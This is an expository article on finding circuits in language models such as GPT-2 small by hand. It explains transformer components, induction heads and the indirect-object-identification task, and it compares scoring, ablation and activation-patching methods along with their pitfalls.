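# Finding circuits in language models by hand: methods, tasks, beginners' practice and reliability

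## Transformer parts and the idea of a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Since 2022, much of the search for circuits has been in language models, which take a piece of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The most common subject is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than current models, but it runs on an ordinary laptop. In a search by hand, people choose each experiment based on the last one and interpret the results themselves.

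GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all later large language models. A transformer has only a few kinds of parts and repeats them many times.

### From tokens to logits

Suppose the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. This prompt becomes fourteen tokens, including the comma. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) mentions that "Ralph" can be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. People who design prompts for circuit work therefore tend to pick names that fit in one token.

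The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. That gives fourteen vectors, one per position. Every later part of the model adds something to these vectors, and nothing overwrites them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream:

```
stream after a layer = stream before it
                     + outputs of the layer's attention heads
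                     + output of the layer's MLP
```

The residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added since. It does no computing of its own, but it is the only route by which one layer can affect another. Layer 9 can use a vector that layer 2 added, unless a layer in between added its negative. Two components can avoid affecting each other by using different directions in the stream. But all the layers share a limited number of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This is why Elhage and colleagues prefer to study the connections between components rather than the raw contents of the stream.

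Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. In the example, some head has to bring the name "Mary" from the fourth position to the last, because the model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which some papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream.

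After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full:

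```
logits = (starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix
```

Everything here refers to the last position. The equation gives each component an additive share in the answer. The dot product of a head's output with the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John" measures how much the head directly raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John". In GPT-2 small these shares need a correction, because the model rescales the final vector just before the unembedding (a step called layer normalisation). The shares also cover only direct effects, so a head that changes a later head's input may be indispensable and still have a share of zero.

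### How an attention head reads and writes

A head does two separable things: it settles which earlier positions to read from, and it settles what to carry over from them. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, a head at position i computes

```
weight on position j:   a_ij = softmax over j of ( x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d )
output at position i:   sum over j ≤ i of  a_ij · x_j · W_OV
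```

where d is the number of dimensions the head works in. W_QK is the product of two learned matrices. One turns x_i into a "query", the other turns x_j into a "key", and a position gets a large weight when its key matches the query. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head can use only the current position and earlier ones. In the field's vocabulary the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. W_OV is also a product of two matrices, and it determines what the head writes once the weights are fixed: the first extracts a "value" from x_j and the second places it back in the stream.

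The separation matters when interpreting a head, because its attention weights show where it reads but not what it writes. A large weight can mean very little. Elhage and colleagues found that heads with nothing to match often put most of their weight on a default token, such as the first in the text, and carry over almost nothing from it.

A head can also use the output of a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the later head reads it when computing its queries, keys or values. These three cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

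An unguided search for a circuit by hand would have to cover a very large number of possibilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, or 144 heads in total, plus 12 MLP layers. The heads alone have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43. Any head can feed any head in a later layer, which gives 9,504 pairs. Each pair can connect through queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible connections before counting MLP layers or token positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit found by hand, which performs the John-and-Mary task and contains 26 heads, or 18 percent of the model's heads. The paper reports 1.1 percent because it counts each head separately at each token position.

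MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they play a small part in most hand-found circuits because they have been harder to understand than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers than with heads, and left them out of most of their analysis.

### What counts as a circuit

Wang and colleagues describe a model as a computational graph. Its nodes are the terms the model computes on the way from input to output, such as the outputs of attention heads, and an edge links two terms when one is used to compute the other. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Northeastern's *Week 8*, the circuits unit of a university course, calls for a "minimal, faithful subgraph", meaning one that has no unnecessary parts and accurately reflects how the full model works.

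A circuit cannot run on its own, because each component takes its input from a stream to which all the earlier components have contributed. To find out what a circuit computes, researchers have to substitute something for everything outside it. Wang and colleagues used average values, taken over similar sentences with unrelated names, but other substitutes can give different results. The claim that certain heads form the circuit for a task therefore depends on the model, the set of prompts, the score and the substitute used for the rest of the network.

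*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that is encoded in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). For the token "dog", the features might be "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". We can learn from a list of features what information is present, but not how the model derived it or what happens to it afterwards. A circuit is supposed to answer those questions.

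Probing has a similar limit. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the current name has occurred before. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. The first pitfall listed in the Northeastern notes is the closely related error of assuming that a component causes a behaviour because it is active during it. To show causation, a researcher has to change the component and observe the effect on the output. One way to do this is patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

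An older, stricter sense of "circuit" requires the researcher to read the algorithm from the weights themselves, the fixed numbers that training produced.

### From image models to language models

The strict sense of "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that join them. Their plainest example is a neuron that responds to curves of one orientation. It takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from a detector of the same orientation form a small grid, with positive values along the shape of the curve. Detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron at the same points. These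 weights can be read as a procedure that checks, at each point along the curve, for a short piece of curve running the same way. The group then set all the weights by hand according to this reading, and the artificial version behaved much like the original.

That is a high standard of evidence, and someone who understands a circuit in this sense should be able to predict what an edit to the weights will do. But the standard depends on each neuron having one meaning, and many neurons have several. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them has to represent 25 different relations. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and described their evidence that the same circuits recur in other networks as anecdotal.

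Language models needed a new approach, because attention heads have no counterpart in networks like InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest transformers they could build and left out the MLP layers. With no layers, a transformer can only predict the next token from the current one, so it learns which words tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). One layer of heads adds patterns of three tokens, in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely. The weights also account for a characteristic mistake. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one function determines where the head attends, another determines what it outputs, and neither takes all three tokens into account.

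Reading weights in this way works, but it scales badly. Even in a one-layer model, multiplying out the W_OV matrix of a single head over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table of 2.5 billion entries. Most later hand-found circuits, including the one from Wang and colleagues, have whole heads as their nodes, apply to one family of prompts, and rest mainly on interventions on activations. This approach can handle a real model, including its MLP layers, but it lacks the guarantee about other prompts that a full account of the weights would provide. Rai and colleagues count both kinds of work as circuit studies, along with some that traces only the general flow of information through a model, so the claims in two papers that each report "a circuit" may differ considerably in strength.

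### Induction heads, the smallest worked example

Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models that do something one layer of heads cannot, and named them induction heads. The mechanism is the simplest case of two heads producing a behaviour together.

In the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the tokenizer has split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the correct next token is "urs". The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies what is there. At the first "urs", it therefore adds a vector to the stream that means "the token before this one was D". In the second layer, the induction head at the final "D" forms a query from the current token, which matches keys marked "preceded by D". The first "urs" has such a key, so the head attends to it. The head's W_OV matrix copies the attended token, which raises the logit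 for "urs". Once "urs" is in place, the same two heads will promote "ley".

This is K-composition, in which the first head changes the keys that the second head uses. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to change the keys, so it has no induction heads. Its keys contain only a token and its position, with no information about the neighbouring token. At best, it can promote an earlier token that plausibly follows the current one in general, regardless of what came after the current token's earlier occurrence in the text.

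Elhage and colleagues supported this account with three kinds of evidence. First, they measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. They found significant composition only through keys, and only from a single first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token. (A bug in a software library caused errors in the published diagram of these measurements, and they later added a corrected one.) Second, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary word statistics would not have helped them do so. Third, they checked the weights of the matrices that do the matching and the copying. If the account is right, both should map tokens to themselves and so have mostly positive eigenvalues, as they did for the induction heads.

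The last check does not seem circular, even though the heads first drew attention because of their strong K-composition. As the authors argue, strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in particular. They also concede that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, and that it is possible to construct matrices that pass the test while lowering some tokens' own scores.

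*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, looked for induction heads in larger models. The weights of these models were too hard to analyse, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. An induction head became any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The researchers applied this test to 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning.

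From this, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The heads would then also have to match earlier passages that only resemble the current one, as the researchers observed some doing in translation. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, where removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but only correlational for large models.

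The new definition made induction heads easy to find but is less informative about how they work, because it tests a head's behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that models that keep position information in the residual stream can use a second algorithm for induction, and GPT-2 small is such a model. Calling one of its heads an induction head because it passes the random-token test therefore means only that the head matches and copies. Finding out whether a previous-token head supplies its keys takes a separate experiment. The early papers also did not explain why a model should have several induction heads at once, and *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how they form in training, still describes their diversity as little understood.

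### Localisation and explanation

Finding the components that matter for a behaviour is a separate task from explaining what each one does. Ferrando and colleagues divide the field's methods in roughly the same way, into those that localise a behaviour and those that decode the information in a model's activations.

In the Dursley example, localisation would identify two heads and the connection between them, because disturbing any of the three lowers the logit for "urs". The explanation is that the first head marks each position with the token before it, and the second matches those marks against the current token. But disturbing the second head would also lower the logit if that head instead promoted any earlier token that commonly follows a "D", as the copying heads of a one-layer model do. The random-token experiment distinguishes these two explanations, which further localisation on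 ordinary text could not have done.

An induction head's attention pattern is easy to interpret, but someone who looked only at the pattern could correctly describe what the head does and still miss the earlier head it depends on.

Students using the Northeastern notes are asked to explain how and why a model computes something, as well as where. Published circuits usually come with such an explanation for only some of their parts. Wang and colleagues assign a role to each of the 26 heads in their circuit, but they did not study the MLP layers in the same way. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm to performance on the task, but knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do it, so those layers matter as a group. Wang and colleagues leave the question of what the layers contribute to future work.

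## Choosing a behaviour, the prompts and the score

A search for a circuit needs a task, which consists of a set of prompts, a right answer for each and a score. A behaviour such as "GPT-2 small is good at finishing sentences about people" is too loose to start from. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of "gave", and the model should supply the indirect object, Mary, who receives the drink.

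### What makes a behaviour suitable

In 2022, shortly before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research asked the public for more behaviours of this kind. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Redwood, which does research on AI safety. The request set three conditions. The behaviour should occur in the text the model learned from. A simple rule should give the expected answer, preferably one that a short program can apply. And GPT-2 small, which is bad at most things, should follow the rule.

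Acronyms meet all three conditions. After "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA". The rule is to join the initial letters, and a simple text search can find where it applies in a training corpus. For IOI, the rule is to give the name that has appeared only once so far, but such sentences are harder to find automatically. Other candidates included choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and supplying the next citation number in an article. Redwood was less interested in closing brackets and in near copies of known examples.

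Redwood required only that the model give the expected answer a high probability, even if another token ranked first. A full circuit study needs better performance than that, because researchers find components by disrupting them and measuring how far the score falls, and a score that starts near zero has little room to fall. One reader tried unit conversion with prompts such as "Fresno is 204 miles (". GPT-2 small mostly got the format of the answer right and the number wrong. Someone could still study how the model produces a three-digit number of kilometres, but that would be a different task from converting units.

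If the model succeeds only some of the time, researchers can drop the prompts it gets wrong. In the docstring task, a four-layer model has to supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and it is right on 60 to 65 percent of prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed only the prompts the model got right. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds, but it leaves the failures unexplained.

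The answer should also be a single token, because researchers can then score it from the logits at the last position. In a longer answer, each token depends on the ones before it, and researchers have to decide how to combine the scores. Several tokens may be acceptable, though. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is right.

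### Templates

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as

```
Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]
```

They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. A single template allows 9,900 combinations of B and A. Every word on the lists is one token long, so all prompts from one template have the same length, and a given position always has the same grammatical role. This let them average a head's output over many prompts, position by position. They computed the averages separately for each template, because the fifth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another.

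Each template also comes in a version with the first two names swapped. Otherwise the indirect object would always be the second name, and a model that just copied the second name would seem able to do the task.

Templates let researchers change one fact and hold the rest constant, but filling them in at random produces some strange sentences. In one, Elizabeth decides to give someone a bone. A dog would be a plausible recipient, so the model may assign a lower probability to a person's name for reasons unrelated to IOI.

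### Clean and corrupted pairs

Most experiments compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a chosen way. Researchers can then use patching to find the components that respond to the difference. The prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways of corrupting an IOI prompt. Applied to the store sentence, with only the names shown, they include:

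| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Mary | nothing (clean) | everything |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | which name is repeated, and so the answer and its position | both names and their order |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | the answer | its position as the second name |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | the names | the pattern of repetition |
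| John and Mary … Alice | none | the repetition | the two names in the first clause |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | none | the names and the repetition | the grammar, the place and the object |

Wang and colleagues call prompts of the last kind ABC prompts because each contains three different names. An ABC prompt uses neither of the original names, and no name occurs twice, so the IOI rule no longer picks out an answer. The sentence still has names in the same places and still describes a person giving something to somebody.

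An early version of their work shows why removing the repetition matters. They knocked out a component by replacing its output with its average over ordinary IOI prompts. That average doesn't identify the repeated name, but it still indicates that a name was repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats one. Knocking out the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to do little harm. Averaging over ABC prompts avoids this problem because they don't repeat a name.

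Which names are replaced can also affect which components a researcher finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the known IOI heads using different corruptions. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. When they changed both names in the first clause, almost every method they tried detected all three.

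Zhang and Nanda also compared name replacement to an older technique, which leaves the prompt unchanged and adds random noise to the vectors of the chosen tokens. On clean prompts, the three copying heads put an average of 58 percent of their attention on the indirect object. After the noise, they put 26 percent on one of the two names in the first clause and 21 percent on the other. Replacing a name gives the model another normal sentence, and the heads attend to the new answer as usual. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information from it, so Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible.

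A pair of prompts can't reveal components that are unaffected by the change between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" before "is the leader of". The comparison can reveal components that deal with the person, but misses any that only establish that the answer is a country. They advise making small changes while exploring, and confirming a finished circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

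### Three scores

For the store sentence, the usual scores are

```
logit difference       = logit(Mary) − logit(John)
probability difference = P(Mary) − P(John)
accuracy               = share of prompts that the model gets right
```

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". "Mary" may still not be very probable, because the model also assigns probability to the rest of the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name over their prompts was 49 percent.

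Accuracy can mean that "Mary" beats "John", or that "Mary" beats every other token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only "Mary", "John" and "the" have any real chance of coming next:

| Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | Logit difference | Probability difference | "Mary" beats "John" | "Mary" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 6 | 3.0 | 0.25 | yes | no |
| 5, 4.5, 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | yes | yes |

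The model does far better on the first prompt when scored by logit difference, and about equally well on both when scored by probability difference. If only the top token counts, it fails on the first prompt and succeeds on the second.

The scores also diverge in real measurements. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day". The average logit difference fell 65 percent, from 3.55 to 1.23, while the probability of the right name fell only from 49 to 36 percent. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent.

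Hsu and colleagues report a sharper disagreement for the docstring task. A hand-found circuit kept 2.884 of the full model's logit difference of 3.661, or 79 percent, but it was correct on only 54 percent of the prompts, while the full model was correct on all of them. The average logit difference can stay high even when the circuit slightly favours a wrong answer on many prompts. The usual score for the greater-than task is the total probability of the acceptable years minus that of the unacceptable ones. The full model scores 0.817 out of a possible 1 on this measure and is correct 99.2 percent of the time.

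Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Like the logits, the logit difference is a sum of the components' direct contributions. A probability is not such a sum, and an increase of 2 in one logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so a component may contribute substantially without affecting it. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide during exploration, but it can be a useful check on a finished circuit.

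Probability can also miss heads that lower the score of the right name, as Zhang and Nanda showed with two such heads. They copied activations from clean runs into runs on ABC prompts, where the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005. They detected both heads using logit difference but neither using probability, because a harmful head can hardly lower a probability that small.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when "John" becomes less likely as well as when "Mary" becomes more likely. In a corrupted run, "John" often has a much higher logit than "Mary". An intervention that simply damages the model tends to shrink this gap, and so look as if it had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately.

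A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage because they treat IOI as a choice between two names. If the task were to explain why the model produces a name at all, the same head would be essential.

### Is GPT-2 small right 99 percent of the time, or 80?

Wang and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts and found that the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them. A prompt counts as a success on this measure even if the model's first choice is "the". Hsu and colleagues also report a success rate of about 99 percent for the model.

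*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) had the model write a continuation for each of 300 prompts and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7 percent. The paper describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their 99.3 percent measures something else.

The prompts also differed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used four sentence templates and eight objects, including "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255, so its accuracy without that object would have been 92.5 percent. The failure rate with "the keys" ranged from 75 to 93.3 percent across five random draws of prompts, so the effect was not limited to one sample. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute their objects to Wang and colleagues' lists, but the templates in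 the IOI paper put "a" before every object, which does not fit "the keys".

It is unclear why accuracy is so low on the keys prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered whether the word "keys" was interfering with the task by activating a direction in the residual stream associated with cryptographic keys. Removing that direction did not raise accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. A simpler possibility is that the model predicts "the" after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". That would count as a failure here, even if the model still ranked "Mary" above "John".

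The 99.3 percent figure is the right one for a study of how the model chooses between two names, but it does not measure how often GPT-2 small would complete such sentences with the correct name.

### The streetlight problem

Redwood's researchers picked IOI largely because they expected to be able to explain it. A rule with distinct steps seemed more likely to correspond to distinct components, and a single circuit seemed more likely to produce the whole behaviour. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who searches under a streetlight for something he lost elsewhere, because the light is better there. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general.

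Even IOI was less uniform than they had hoped. The logit difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 40 percent. They had no good explanation for this, and they suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

They also looked at how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "was". This choice has some properties of a good task, since both words are very common and the logit difference between them is easy to compute. But no short rule predicts the answer, which may depend on the tense of nearby verbs, a date, or whether the subject is still alive. The choice seemed to come from a huge number of small effects, whereas in IOI only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference.

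This was a preliminary attempt, so it is weak evidence about "is" and "was", and weaker still about language models in general. Still, Redwood's researchers guessed that the task was more typical than IOI of what language models mostly do. If they were right, the published circuits make language models look easier to explain than they are. People chose the tasks partly because they expected to find a circuit, so we can't infer from the number of successes how often a behaviour has one.

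They defended starting with easy cases by arguing that researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviours, even in tiny models. They thought a problem that was probably solvable was a sensible place to develop methods, and their work on such cases had already led to causal scrubbing, a general procedure for testing explanations. They also saw an advantage in studying GPT-2 small rather than toy models because, like a larger model, it has many other behaviours that could get in the way. Wang and colleagues compare a detailed study of one task to the study of a model organism in biology, which can reveal things that also occur in other species.

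This seems a good argument for the methods, and for looking elsewhere for the phenomena found in IOI. It applies less to cases like "is" and "was", where Redwood's researchers did not know how to apply existing techniques, or even how to state what an explanation should achieve. They thought that research on better techniques might well be more valuable than studying more easy cases, and that easy cases could start to yield less after ten or so more projects.

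## Finding which components matter

Once researchers have prompts and a score, they usually start with measurements that leave the model unchanged, because these need only an ordinary run on each prompt. The measurements can narrow GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to a few candidates. Researchers then intervene on those heads to test whether they affect the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

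Because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, a researcher can divide the logit difference among the components. This is called direct logit attribution:

```
direct contribution of c = (output of c at the last position) · (u_Mary − u_John)
```

Here u_Mary and u_John are the unembedding vectors for the two names. The researcher computes this for every head and MLP layer, averages over the prompts, and looks for the largest values. Wang and colleagues ignored the model's final rescaling when they compared heads' outputs with the two names, because the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

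A head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, so the researcher can also divide its contribution by source:

```
contribution of c through position j = a_j · (x_j · W_OV) · (u_Mary − u_John)
```

where a_j is the head's attention weight on position j. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such a division to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute to the next token. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream after each layer. As Rai and colleagues explain, this gives the tokens that the stream favours at that depth, so a researcher can see roughly where "Mary" overtakes "John".

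A large direct contribution shows that a component's output points towards the answer, but not that the component computed it. The method also misses indirect effects and tends to overstate the importance of late layers. In the model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked units from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, hardly more than the 29 percent for the earlier half.

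Direct logit attribution also goes wrong when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found this in a four-layer model. The output of one first-layer head stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its negative and cancelled about 91 percent of it. To check that these heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers removed its output from their value inputs. After the third layer's attention, 91 percent of the output was still in the stream, compared with 12 percent normally.

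Direct logit attribution counts the original output and its cancellation as separate contributions of opposite sign, although little of either is left in the final sum. This can make the head that produced the output look important when it isn't. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and according to the attribution, the first-layer head contributed to "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed this head unrelated text 300 times, its apparent contribution to "bottom" stayed the same, so it could not have depended on the sentence. The contributions of four other heads with high attributions changed greatly in the same test.

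Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, because a fixed preference for one token then tends to cancel out. IOI prompts do this if the names swap roles often enough. For example, a head that always favours "Mary" over "John" helps when Mary is the indirect object and hurts when John is. They studied one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

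### Reading attention patterns

After finding a head with a large direct contribution, researchers usually look at where it attends. Wang and colleagues did this for the three heads that most favoured the right name. At the last position, these heads put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

The pattern alone could not establish this, so Wang and colleagues checked the heads' outputs. Over 500 prompts, they found a correlation above 0.81 between a head's attention to a name and how far its output pointed towards that name's logit. They also calculated what each head would output if it attended to only one name. They multiplied the vector at the name's position after the first MLP layer by the head's W_OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95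 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Two other heads in the same circuit also attend to the names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Someone looking only at attention patterns could easily mistake them for copying heads.

A head that attends to a word may be using information about other words, because by the middle layers the vector at a position contains information that earlier heads have brought from elsewhere. One group of IOI heads puts about half of its attention on the second "John", but part of what it passes on is the position of the first "John". These heads hardly attend to the first "John" themselves, and get its position from earlier heads that do.

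### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the score:

```
effect of ablating c = score of the full model − score with c's output replaced
```

A later layer always adds something to the stream and reads the result, so the researcher has to put some value in the place of the missing output. There are three common choices:

| Kind of ablation | Replacement | Information that remains |
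|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | none from the component |
| Mean | the component's average output over a set of reference prompts | whatever all the reference prompts have in common |
| Resampled | the component's output on one other prompt | whatever the two prompts have in common, plus facts about the other prompt |

Setting a component's output to zero can push the model far from its normal operating range. Suppose a head's output in some direction is always between 9 and 11, and later components work properly only when it is near 10. Setting it to zero removes the small variation that carries information, but also shifts the total by about 10. The score may fall because of the shift, even if the information was irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of effect when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used averages instead.

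A large effect means the model does worse with the replacement than with the original output. The experiment does not show what the component does. A small effect is harder to interpret, partly because other heads sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

### A mistake with averages

A small effect can also mean that the replacement still contains the information the researcher meant to remove. This happened in Wang and colleagues' early ablations, which used averages over ordinary IOI prompts.

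Their proposed circuit included two groups of heads that detect the repeated name. According to their explanation, the model needs these heads to tell John from Mary. But ablating the heads with these averages hardly changed performance. Taken at face value, this meant the heads were unimportant and a central part of the explanation was wrong.

Replacing a head's output with its average over prompts can fail to show that the head matters. For example, a head might write 1 in some direction if the current name has occurred before and 0 if it has not. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the head writes 1 on every prompt. Its average is therefore also 1, and replacing its output with the average changes nothing.

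On ABC prompts, which Wang and colleagues used instead, the imaginary head always writes 0, so ablating it with their average removes the signal.

In general, ablation can detect only information that differs between a component's original output and its replacement, so a researcher has to check what the two have in common before concluding that the component is unimportant.

The features that the original and replacement prompts should share depend on the question, as Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) showed in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completes with another number 88.1 percent of the time. The researchers replaced heads' outputs with those from either a run with random noise added to the number's vector or a run on a prompt with a different number. The table gives the probability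 of a numerical completion after each replacement. Head 5.6 is head 6 of layer 5, counting both from zero.

| Heads replaced | Output from a run with noise | Output from a prompt with another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. An output from a prompt with another number preserves this information, so the second method leaves the probability unchanged. The method is useful for studying how the model uses the size of the number, because it excludes heads that only recognise numbers. It would be a poor choice for finding out why the model writes a number at all.

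### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a prompt chosen to differ in one particular fact. It needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the components' outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved clean one. Let everything after that component recompute as usual, and record the score.

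Zhang and Nanda express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

```
recovered share = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)
```

Suppose that the clean prompt has the names "John and Mary … John" and the corrupted prompt has "John and Mary … Mary". The score in both runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit difference | Preferred name |
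|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | Mary |
| Corrupted | −3 | John |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output | 1.5 | Mary |

The recovered share is (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Changing one head's output has moved the result three quarters of the way from the corrupted value to the clean one. A share of 0.5 would make the two names equally likely, and a negative share would mean the patch had made "John" even more likely.

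The shares recovered by patching individual heads can add up to more than one. If a head with a share of 0.75 gets its information from an earlier head, patching the earlier head might also recover 0.75. A share of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the head contributes 75 percent of the total effect.

This experiment tests whether the clean value of one component is sufficient to restore the answer when everything else starts from the corrupted prompt. To test whether the clean value is necessary, the researcher patches in the other direction, putting one component's saved output from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the score falls, the clean value was necessary to maintain the model's answer.

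The same head can give very different results in the two tests. Suppose that putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2, a loss of 1 out of a gap of 6, or 0.17. The head is then largely sufficient but hardly necessary. This would happen if a second head supplied the same information. Restoring either head would be enough in the corrupted run, and corrupting the first head in the clean run would leave the second still working.

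Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two simple circuits, in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and C produces the answer:

| Circuit | Clean value into the corrupted run finds | Corrupted value into the clean run finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

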